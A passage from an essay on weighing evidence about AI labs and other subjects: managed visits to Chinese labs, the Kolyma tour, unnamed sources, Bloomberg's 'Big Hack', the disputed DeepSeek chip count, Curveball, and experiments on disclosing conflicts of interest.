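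Visitors may repeat a host's slogan as their own finding. White wrote that open source "is in the DNA" of Chinese labs, and that every lab he visited treated it as the default. Colville heard a non-technical employee at one company say that open source was in their DNA, and thought the remark reflected the government's position. The phrase is common, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Xu, however, found the labs divided, and some saw no point in giving away models of a trillion parameters or more.

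### Three people at one conference

Foreigners could also attend the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and this time they could choose their own sessions. Asia Society published notes by three attendees. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and largely leave the risk of losing control of AI out of their priorities. Paul Triolo wrote that China's AI safety community had "come a long way" and described a growing network of institutions that evaluate models. Ran Guo's strongest impression was that many Chinese practitioners approach AI governance through data policy.

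These impressions are compatible because each observer met different people. Graylin drew on lab leaders and people close to the regulators. Triolo followed the evaluators closely, including the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Guo went to forums on data and health. A session on AI safety attracts people who work on it, so a visitor can learn that they exist and what they are doing, but not how much attention they get from the companies building the models. Triolo acknowledged part of this gap, noting little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release.

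Lab leaders also told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop publishing their models, but in the same month Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin suggested that the labs might not know yet, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions might be narrow. Another possibility is that some of the leaders knew but preferred not to tell a foreigner.

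### When candour is risky

Wang noticed that researchers at different labs gave almost the same modest answer to questions about the future, which was that they wanted AI to replace them. She called this "the wisdom of what not to say". Foreign visitors may publish any remark, so joking about being replaced is a safe way to answer.

Self-censorship can make very different situations look the same. Suppose 40 percent of researchers privately worry about catastrophic risks, but only one in ten of those would tell a foreign visitor with a manager in the room. In 50 conversations, the visitor would hear this worry roughly twice. The visitor would hear it just as often if only 4 percent were worried and all of them spoke freely. More conversations with a manager present won't distinguish the two cases, but private ones might.

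The setting of a remark therefore matters as much as its wording. In a conference room, Colville asked a well-known policy expert whether open-source AI was a concern. The expert had just told the group that Chinese safety researchers feared ordinary individuals could now advance frontier models. But after a brief pause, the expert answered "no" and said that open source helps poorer countries develop. A reader should give more weight to the earlier remark, because the expert volunteered it and it fits less well with the official position.

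Visitors hold back as well. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China around the July conference, travelled on a business visa and published nothing until he was home. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he attributed nothing to any person or institution, and warned that most of the people he had talked to spoke English, and that English speakers in China are a separate social class. Lambert told Shao that he wanted good relations with the labs so they would discuss more sensitive matters later. That is sensible, but it gives him a reason to be gentle now. Chinese readers have fewer such visitors to rely on because, as Lambert noted, visa problems make it very hard for Chinese researchers to travel the other way.

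### The vice president in Kolyma

The danger of managed visits is clearest when someone later finds out what the hosts hid. In May 1944, US Vice President Henry Wallace toured Kolyma, a gold-mining region in the Soviet far east, with Owen Lattimore, a leading American scholar of Asia. Wallace later described the miners as "big, husky young men" who had come from European Russia. Lattimore wrote admiringly in National Geographic about greenhouses that grew vegetables for the miners.

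Kolyma was one of the deadliest parts of the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. Elinor Lipper, a former prisoner there, described the preparations for Wallace's visit in a memoir that appeared in English in 1951. The authorities pulled down the watchtowers, kept prisoners out of sight for days and filled the shop windows with goods. At a farm on the itinerary, office workers replaced the prisoners who normally looked after the pigs. In 1952 Wallace published an article called "Where I Was Wrong".

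Nothing suggests that AI labs are hiding anything remotely like this. The case is relevant because both men were sincere and Lattimore was an expert, yet neither saw through the arrangements. A witness whom the hosts had not chosen corrected the record. In 1968 Lattimore defended himself in the New Statesman by saying it had not been his role to snoop on his hosts. Xu gave a milder version of this reason for not pressing Chinese labs about smuggled chips, writing that the group had "no interest in being naughty guests". His courtesy is understandable, and he was open about it.

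### What insiders miss

Lipper knew about Kolyma because she had lived there, and insiders are usually better witnesses than visitors on whatever they worked on themselves. But labs also control what their own staff can see. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues the company had admitted to the project. An engineer on another team could have worked there throughout and known little more about o1 than an outsider.

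Seniority doesn't guarantee access either. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In China, Lambert suspected that senior leaders whom the group didn't meet usually decided whether to publish a model. The researchers who trained a model can explain how it works, but may only be guessing about why the company released it.

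Suppose that each month after an employee leaves a lab, a tenth of their remaining accurate knowledge of it goes out of date. About half of what they knew when they left will still be right after six months, and 28 percent after a year. The real rate varies by subject. Chip counts and release plans can change within weeks, whereas working habits may last for years.

Che's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* features an interview with Zhang Chi, who worked in the company's AI division from 2025 to 2026 and now teaches at Peking University. Zhang described two-hour naps and the widespread use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and said that the gap with leading American labs was widening. He is an excellent source on office routines such as the naps, but the gap depends on both sides and keeps changing, so his view of it should be dated and compared with published test results.

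People who leave and talk are also an unrepresentative group, often biased in the opposite direction from the speakers a host chooses. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 employees think its safety work is poor. If half of these critics leave within a year, along with a tenth of the other 80, 10 of the 18 leavers will be critics. If a journalist interviewed all 18, 56 percent would say that safety was poor, although only 20 percent of the original staff believed it. The critics may still be right, since a fifth of the staff can notice something the rest have missed, but their share of the leavers doesn't show how common their view is within the lab.

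### Questions for a returning visitor

Most visitors can answer the following questions in a few minutes:

- Which labs did you ask to visit, and which of them refused?
- Who arranged and paid for the trip, and what did the hosts hope you would say afterwards?
- Who chose the people you met, and were their managers or communications staff present?
- How long did you talk, in what language, and on what date?
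- Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you?
- What did you decide not to ask?
- Had you discussed it with your companions before you wrote it down?
- What surprised you that the hosts seemed not to have planned?

The answers help to identify which claims selection makes unreliable. These are mostly claims about what is typical, such as "most labs" or "researchers don't worry about this". Selection affects claims that something exists much less. In the invented example, the delegation was badly wrong about the share of labs with safety staff but right that at least six labs had them.

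Even a biased sample can set a limit on the true figure if the reader knows what impression the hosts wanted to give. The delegation saw the labs most likely to have safety staff, so the true share of labs with such staff was probably no higher than two thirds.

Admissions that hurt the host are also good evidence. A founder told Wang that the company had to buy Huawei chips but didn't use them. Lambert heard much the same from labs that did little inference. It is awkward for a Chinese founder to tell foreigners that the company isn't using domestic chips it was required to buy, whereas complaining about a shortage of Nvidia chips can help a company that wants export controls lifted. Job advertisements, which no host selected for visitors, support part of this account. Wu and colleagues found from them that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

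Hosts may reveal more than they intend. One lab told Lambert how long it had taken to pre-train a model, and he was astonished that it had accepted the risk of such a long run. He inferred that its largest cluster of chips must be fairly small, since a bigger one would have finished sooner. Another specialist could check that reasoning, although it relies on a number the lab chose to share.

Accidents and unrehearsed answers are often the best material, although a skilful host can fake a slip. In Shenzhen, Colville asked the head of public relations at a company that sells AI toys and wearables how many AI products she had at home. She had two fluffy toys and a translator. One household is weak evidence about China as a whole, but her answer didn't help her employer's sales pitch. At the Shanghai conference, Labenz offered his hand to a walking robot, and the woman behind it, who was operating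 it by remote control, shook her head.

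## How do newsrooms vet unnamed sources, and when do two sources count as one?

Readers can write to Nathan Lambert or Alex Colville and ask who arranged a meeting, but they can't question "a person familiar with the matter", so they depend on what the reporter and editors asked. Large newsrooms publish their rules for using unnamed sources, which show what someone should have checked before a story used one.

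### What the rules require

Reuters' *Standards & Values* says journalists must weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and cross-check the information wherever possible. Reuters prefers two sources, but in exceptional cases it will publish a story from one, with special authorisation, if it trusts that person and they have direct knowledge. Reporters may not write "sources" when they have only one.

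The Associated Press (AP), the large American news agency, is stricter about the number of sources. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?*, it routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, and its reporters should describe a source's motive where relevant. AP (2024) accepts information from unnamed sources but not opinion or speculation, and the reporter's manager must know who the source is.

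At NPR, the American public radio network, a few senior editors decide whether to use an unnamed source. According to Ashford-Grooms (2025) in *Who said that?*, they ask whether the public needs the information, whether the reporter could get it another way, whether the source is who they claim to be and is in a position to know, and whether speaking openly would harm the source.

| | Reuters | AP | NPR |
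|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge | Essential if there is only one source | Essential | Source must be in a position to know |
| Motive | Journalist weighs it | Story describes it where relevant | Story explains why the source wants anonymity |
| Who knows the name | A supervisor can ask for it | A manager must know it | Senior editors vet the source with the reporter |
| Second source | Preferable | Normally essential | No stated minimum |

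These rules cover access and motive, which the Admiralty Code's letters leave out. But readers never see most of what the editors learn. Reporters typically explain that an official asked for anonymity because he "was not authorized to speak". That doesn't explain why he talked, which might be to kill a policy he dislikes. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends describing how the source knows, as in "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing". If a story has no such description, the source's access may be second-hand.

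Outsiders can't easily tell whether newsrooms follow their own rules. Okrent (2004), who represented readers as the New York Times' public editor, wrote in *Daniel Okrent’s 2004 New York Times Column Even More Relevant Today* that the most important part of the paper's new policy was the requirement that a ranking editor know the source's name, but that nobody could check this independently. The paper's standards editor later did occasional spot checks, according to iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy*.

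Stricter approval seems to lead reporters to use fewer unnamed sources. In March 2016 the Times began requiring a conversation with one of its top editors before it ran any story whose main point depended on an unnamed source (Poynter, 2016). Four months later the paper estimated that its use of such sources had fallen by about 30 percent (Poynter, 2016), but it did not measure whether the remaining ones were right more often.

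### Seventeen sources and no chip

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, a story with far more sources than any of these rules require. Robertson and Riley (2018) reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards sold by Supermicro, an American company, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. They wrote that 17 people had confirmed the manipulation of the hardware "and other elements of the attacks". The 17 included six current or former American officials, three Apple insiders and two people at Amazon's cloud business.

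The 17 people did not all confirm every claim. Four of the six officials said that Apple was a victim. The claim that a unit of the Chinese army had inserted the chips during manufacturing came from two officials, and the figure of "almost 30 companies" came from one. A reader who remembers "17 sources" will probably think the 30-company figure had more support than it did.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story. Apple wrote to Congress, and the heads of Apple and of Amazon's cloud business called for a retraction, according to DCD's *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*. The Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018). In the first year after the story, according to the technology blog Pixel Envy (2019), the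 director of national intelligence and an official at the National Security Agency had no evidence for it, and an outside investigator found no malicious hardware at Supermicro.

None of these denials is decisive. Such a hack would have embarrassed all three companies, and Supermicro was paying the investigator. Homeland Security may not have known about a secret FBI case. But a company that wants to hide something usually declines to comment, and these issued detailed denials that a single leaked document could have disproved. Some of the testimony supporting Apple was also anonymous, such as a BuzzFeed News interview, retold by Gizmodo, in which an Apple security engineer said nobody had given the company a chip or a motherboard to examine.

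The absence of any chip is stronger evidence. The security expert Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack was plausible but that a photograph would already have appeared if somebody had altered motherboards in large numbers. He added that spies have easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment. Almost five years after Bloomberg published its story, Daring Fireball's *Let’s Check in on Supermicro, the Target of Bloomberg’s ‘The Big Hack’* (2023), a scornful blog post, noted that nobody had found a chip.

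The absence of any publicly known chip after five years counts more against a large claim than a small one. Suppose the sources and denials together leave a reader 70 percent sure of the story. If almost 30 companies had received these chips, there might be a one in ten chance that none would become public in that time, compared with certainty if the chips never existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, and the reader's belief falls to 19 percent. In a more modest version, spies altered a few boards and the FBI quietly removed them. If such boards had an even chance of staying secret, belief in that version would fall only from 70 to 54 percent.

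Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up, *The Long Hack*, moved towards a different claim. It conceded that the first article had captured "only part of a larger chain of events" in which American officials investigated repeated Chinese tampering with Supermicro's products. Most of its sources were again unnamed, although company documents confirmed some details. Hackett (2021) responded with an article titled *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. Evidence of other tampering would make the 2018 story somewhat more plausible, but it would not show that the chips existed.

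It is still unclear how so many sources could have been wrong. One possibility is that several officials had read or heard about the same mistaken intelligence report. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted by name in the 2018 article, raised another when he told the podcast Risky Business that he had explained to one of the reporters how such an implant could work in theory, and was uneasy when the published attack matched his explanation so closely. If a reporter describes a theory to each source and asks whether it sounds right, the sources may agree because of what the reporter told them. A second-source rule doesn't protect against this, but Reuters' advice to try to disprove a story might, especially if it leads an editor to ask for the chip.

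### How often unnamed sources are right

Newsrooms don't publish accuracy scores for their unnamed sources, and surveys only measure what readers think of such sources. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68 percent of Americans said that an anonymous source affects whether they find a story credible.

Merger rumours are a useful substitute because they are common, usually come from unnamed people, and turn out true or false within a reasonable time. In *Rumor Has It* (2015), finance researchers Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura studied about 500 merger rumours dating from 2000 to 2011. They counted a rumour as accurate if the target company received a public takeover bid within a year, and 33 percent met that test.

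Rumours were more likely to come true if the journalist was experienced, had relevant specialised education and knew the industry. They were less likely to come true if the article used vague language or was about a famous company with broad appeal to readers. Ahern and Sosyura attributed this to newspapers' incentive to print exciting stories. Investors didn't fully allow for these differences. The target's share price rose by about 4 percent on average on the day of the rumour, then lost part of that gain over the next two weeks.

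A rumour that has only a one-third chance of being right can still be strong evidence. If 3 percent of similar companies receive a bid in a normal year, a rumour that raises the chance to 33 percent has a likelihood ratio of about 16. An analyst can therefore be right to take a report seriously even while thinking it is probably false. The study also counted a rumour as wrong if the companies were negotiating but failed to agree, so the sources were probably right about the talks more often than about the bids.

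Reports about DeepSeek's V4 had the same problem. In January 2026 The Information reported that the model would come out around mid-February. On 24 February Reuters wrote that it was due "as soon as next week", which meant early March. DeepSeek released it on 24 April, roughly ten weeks after the first predicted date and more than seven weeks after the second. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) gives the release date as 23 April, which was the date in American time zones.

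Most readers will have taken "as soon as" as a forecast, although strictly it gives only the earliest possible date, so Reuters wasn't wrong. Ahern and Sosyura associated this kind of vague wording with less accurate stories. DeepSeek is also now famous enough to attract weak rumours. Other predictions about V4 failed too. ChinaTalk noted that outsiders had expected it to handle images as well as text, but it handled only text.

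The sources may have described DeepSeek's plans correctly. In an account from the Beijing outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, insiders blamed the delay on moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, on changes in how the company made decisions, and on a serious training failure in mid-2025. That failure alone can't explain the missed dates, since it happened before anyone reported those dates, but continued trouble with Huawei's chips could. Two reports are too few to give an error rate, but they suggest treating a leaked launch date as the start of a range of several months, because unexpected problems delay a model much more often than they bring it forward.

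### Where the 50,000 chips came from

In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, many people repeated that the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The best-known version came from Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI labs. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he told CNBC, adding that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of American export controls. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quoted Wang and reported Elon Musk's response, "Obviously".

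In November 2024 Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, had already posted on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two versions that Nvidia made for China to comply with export rules, the H800 and the H20. About a week after Wang's interview, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the total at around 50,000 and warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

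| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 10,000 | No |
| H800 | about 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | apparently most of the rest, about 30,000 | Yes, in January 2025 |

Wang's version therefore had about five times as many H100s. If he was right, DeepSeek had 50,000 chips that it should never have been able to get, whereas SemiAnalysis's estimate implied about 10,000 such chips and others that DeepSeek could have bought legally.

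Wang didn't say where his understanding came from. He may have had his own source, but a simple explanation is that he, or someone he talked to, turned "Hopper" into "H100". The shared round number supports this. Suppose that an independent estimate would be about 50,000 one time in ten, while a copied one always would. If copying and independence seemed equally likely before comparing the numbers, the match makes copying 91 percent likely. The match would be weaker evidence of copying if both sources had counted the chips accurately, since accurate counts agree, but then they would probably also agree on the type of chip.

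The claim continued to spread. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) repeated Wang's figure, but described most of the suspicion as speculation and found no evidence that DeepSeek had received smuggled H100s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same week that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips. He got the chip type right and acknowledged that he couldn't be certain, although he was also arguing for tighter export controls. In April a US House committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of currently restricted chips. By then the restricted chips included H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally.

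By this point a reader could have heard the claim from Wang, Musk, Amodei, SemiAnalysis and Congress, though all five may have relied on a single estimate. In circular reporting, several outlets repeat one original claim and people mistake the repetition for confirmation. This can happen even if everyone repeats the number in good faith, and the last person can sincerely say that it has been widely reported.

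Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's own estimate. The article introduces the figures with "we believe" and refers readers to a paid product for details. The firm follows chip sales closely, so its estimate deserves more weight than Wang's, but it doesn't become more reliable when others repeat it.

DeepSeek's own figures mostly don't contradict the estimate, though they may seem to. Sherwood News reported that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the company's paper, and that Liang Wenfeng had said the company owned 10,000 A100s, an older chip. A lab can train one model on 2,048 chips and own many thousands more. Similarly, the training cost DeepSeek published covers one run, not the whole company's spending.

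Governments can be part of circular sourcing too. Reuters described the unnamed official's allegation about V4 and Blackwell chips as US government confirmation of an earlier story in The Information, but readers can't tell whether the government had its own evidence.

### The arithmetic of copying

Two reports are independent if, given whether the claim is true, neither makes the other more likely. Multiplying their likelihood ratios then gives the combined ratio. If each of two independent sources would report a claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, each report has a ratio of 3, and the two together have a ratio of 9.

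Now suppose the second source simply repeats the first with probability 0.8, and otherwise makes up its own mind as before. Once the first source has reported the claim, the chance that the second will do so is:

> if the claim is true: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92
>
> if the claim is false: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

The second report's ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1. Multiplying by the first source's 3 gives about 3.3, so the second source adds almost nothing. The table shows the results of varying the chance of copying for a reader who began at 30 percent.

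| Chance that the second source copies | Ratio of the second report | Total ratio | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 56% |

Even a one-in-five chance of copying cuts the combined ratio by more than a third, because an independent source would rarely confirm a false claim, while a copier always does. Adding more copiers helps very little. If nine more outlets each had a 0.8 chance of repeating the first one, all ten together would have a ratio of about 6.8, still lower than the ratio for two independent sources.

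The second-source rules only partly solve this. An editor can check that a newsroom's own two sources are different people and ask whether they have talked to each other. But if two rival newsrooms each cite an unnamed official, neither will reveal the name, so neither can tell whether they talked to the same person. Readers who see the story in both places can't tell either.

Whether two sources count as one also depends on the claim. If the two people who told The Information about Liang's forecast of Huawei chip deliveries hadn't compared notes, they are two sources for the claim that he made it, but only one source, Liang, for the claim that Huawei will deliver. Suppose he would make that forecast to investors with probability 0.9 if the chips were coming on time and 0.6 if they weren't. Even if a hundred investors confirmed his words, their reports would raise the odds of on-time delivery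 by a factor of no more than 1.5 (0.9/0.6).

Two articles that share an unusual mistake, an odd phrase or an unexplained round number probably share an origin. Two articles are more likely to be independent if they agree on the main point but each includes details its author couldn't have taken from the other. It also helps to find the earliest version of a claim. The claim about 50,000 H100s, for example, traces back to a broader one about Hopper chips.

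### Curveball

The most damaging recent example of lost provenance was Curveball, the informant whose case helped bring about the American sourcing standards. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, and he told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb described how his account reached American leaders.

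The Germans wouldn't let American officers question Curveball. They passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 of them between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA didn't try to establish whether he was telling the truth, because it saw its role as passing on another service's information. The analysts who received the reports got them through two intelligence agencies, neither of which had properly vetted him for them.

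A large number of reports can mislead even a cautious analyst. Suppose an analyst gave each report a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which is almost worthless, but treated all 100 as independent. The combined ratio would be about 13,800, enough to turn a one percent suspicion into near certainty. But all of the reports came from one man, so if he was inventing the factories, the other 99 reports did nothing to corroborate the first.

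In October 2002 the American agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological weapons. The commission found that this judgment rested almost entirely on Curveball. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited four sources that seemed to corroborate one another. The DIA had concluded in May 2002 that one of them, an Iraqi major, was a fabricator. It had issued a warning without withdrawing his original report, so people who found the report didn't necessarily see the warning. Another asylum seeker, whose account had seemed to support Curveball's, took it back in October 2003.

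Some CIA officers doubted Curveball before the war, after a German official warned one of them that he might be a fabricator. The agency's leaders later disputed what anyone had told them. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, after the invasion, and two months later the agency withdrew his reporting. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story.

The agencies had failed to keep information about the source attached to what he said. The same thing can happen when an analyst writes in a briefing that a lab has 50,000 H100s and cites only the latest article. A colleague who later learns that the estimate was wrong won't know which documents need correcting. Recording who first made the claim, when, and how they knew takes one line and helps colleagues find the documents that repeated it.

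### When a dependent source still helps

Dependence between sources can make evidence stronger when the reader sees only some of the reports or when the reports contradict each other. Toby Pilditch, Ulrike Hahn, Norman Fenton and David Lagnado showed this mathematically in *Dependencies in Evidential Reports* (2020).

To see how the first can happen, suppose a reporter asks two engineers at a lab about a claim. Each has a 0.6 chance of confirming it if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, a ratio of 3. The reporter publishes only if both independently confirm it, so the chance of a story is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false, a ratio of 9. The reporter depends entirely on the engineers, but this helps a reader who never hears from them, because the story combines what both of them knew. This is the best argument for AP's rule on independent sources.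 It also shows why the reader shouldn't count the engineers again if one of them later repeats the claim in public.

When a writer who usually follows a newspaper contradicts it, the contradiction can be informative because such a writer rarely disagrees. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab has cancelled a model, and a newspaper then reports the cancellation with a ratio of 3. An independent writer with the probabilities used earlier would fail to confirm a true story 40 percent of the time and a false one 80 percent of the time, a ratio of 0.5. If that writer fails to confirm the story, the reader should end at 39 percent. Now suppose the second writer normally trusts the newspaper and contradicts it only with strong evidence, 2 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong. If that writer rejects the story, the ratio is 0.1 and the reader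 should end at 11 percent.

A follower's dissent is stronger evidence than an independent source's only if the follower looks at the evidence before deciding whether to agree. In the copying example, the second source repeated the first 80 percent of the time regardless of the facts. When that source doesn't repeat a claim, the ratio is 0.5, the same as for an independent source, because its decision to copy didn't depend on whether the claim was true.

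Pilditch and his colleagues also tested ordinary people, who accepted the assumptions that make dependent reports more informative in these situations but failed to apply them when estimating probabilities. A reader who has learned to distrust repeated claims could make the same mistake by dismissing a newsletter that usually repeats SemiAnalysis the one time it explains why SemiAnalysis has miscounted.

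## Does disclosing a conflict of interest help the reader?

An editor can privately ask an unnamed source about motive, but readers usually learn what a writer stands to gain only if the writer discloses it or a law requires it. Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, partly because nobody has to return a grant or sell shares. But American and British disclosure laws don't cover most of the ties that could affect writing about AI, and in several experiments people who received a disclosure did worse than people who didn't.

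### What the law requires

Nongovernmental witnesses at US House committee hearings must list federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The foreign-money requirement followed a 2014 New York Times investigation into foreign governments' gifts to Washington think tanks, as POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* recounts. The House kept the rule when it readopted its rules in January 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee also asks about foreign money that a witness is still negotiating.

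Witnesses need to list payments only if the payments relate to the subject of the hearing. A think tank that takes a foreign government's money for energy research can therefore send someone to testify about chip exports without disclosing that money. Company money is mostly exempt too. An expert who sits on Nvidia's board would have to say so, but one who owns Nvidia shares or whose institute depends on Nvidia's donations would not. A 2021 resolution would have barred witnesses who knowingly filed false disclosures, but the House never agreed to it, according to the bill-tracking site Legilist.

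The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 covers more kinds of funder. Anyone who does political work in the United States at the request or direction of a "foreign principal" must register and describe the relationship, unless an exemption applies. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that the principal can be a government, a company or a private individual. Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) warns that the law, read literally, could cover think tanks, universities and media organisations. A separate law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors mostly use it for conduct that resembles spying.

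American enforcement has changed direction several times since early 2025:

- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under both laws to conduct like "more traditional espionage", according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026).
- In September 2025 a presidential memorandum steered FARA enforcement towards non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*.
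- Around the end of that year, the Justice Department issued opinions that narrowed important exemptions, as Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes.
- In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions companies and law firms use, but gave no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).
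- In September 2026 it publicly reminded unregistered agents that they could face penalties.

The case closest to policy analysis ended without a verdict. Prosecutors accused Sue Mi Terry, a Korea specialist at Washington think tanks, of secretly working for South Korea's government, but deferred the prosecution in 2026, according to FARA.us. Analysts still have little guidance on when helping a foreign official becomes acting as an agent.

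Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Anyone who agrees to carry out political influence activities in Britain at a foreign government's direction must register within 28 days. A stricter "enhanced tier" covers a much wider range of work for listed states, and people must register that work within 10 days and before it starts (DLA Piper, 2026). Russia and Iran were the first states listed. When a peer asked in May 2026 whether ministers would add China, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied that the law allows this where it is reasonably necessary to protect the country's safety or interests (Parallel Parliament). Private companies fall outside the ordinary tier, so a consultant paid by OpenAI or DeepSeek to influence British policy would not have to register.

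The public register had only 11 entries by 5 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). There may be other registrations, because most enhanced-tier entries stay private and ministers won't say how many exist. Someone's absence from the public register is therefore almost no evidence that they aren't acting under a foreign government's direction. If one in ten people under such direction registered publicly, not finding someone there would lower a 1 percent suspicion to about 0.9 percent. Registering doesn't make an activity illegitimate, according to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier*, and people who register have at least been open about something that others hide.

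Most other disclosure is voluntary. POGO points out that American think tanks and non-profits don't have to name their funders publicly, and none of these three schemes requires newsletter writers to list sponsors or large subscribers.

### The coin jars

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Their paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse without making its recipients sceptical enough. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

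Estimators earned up to $5 a round for accuracy. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. The estimators in one of these two groups saw a note about this in large bold type, directly under the advice. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported these averages:

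| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested about $3.30 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7.10 more when the note disclosed it. Estimators who saw the note discounted the advice by about $4 more than estimators whose advisers had no conflict, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. They also discounted more than estimators in the hidden-conflict group, but that difference could have been chance.

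The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but this was luck. The students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pushed the average up towards the truth. Individual guesses were more scattered and further off than those made without disclosure. The evidence that disclosure increased these errors is fairly strong, but the differences in pay are less certain.

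Cain acknowledged that undervaluing the coins was a flaw in the design, because an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the truth. The team therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses near the university that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

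They offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Others feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, and in a follow-up study participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A smaller group of advisers toned their advice down. An investor who opens a newsletter with "I own shares in this lab" might react in any of these ways.

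People who are told about a conflict of interest rarely know how much to discount the advice. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people lived in the United States. Some were also told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others saw a vague warning like the ones in stockbrokers' small print. Neither kind of warning measurably reduced the suggestion's influence.

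### Pressure to go along

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, advisers recommended one of two dice for a prize draw. Die A was worth more than twice as much to the chooser, but conflicted advisers got a prize draw of their own only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B, 52 percent of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it.

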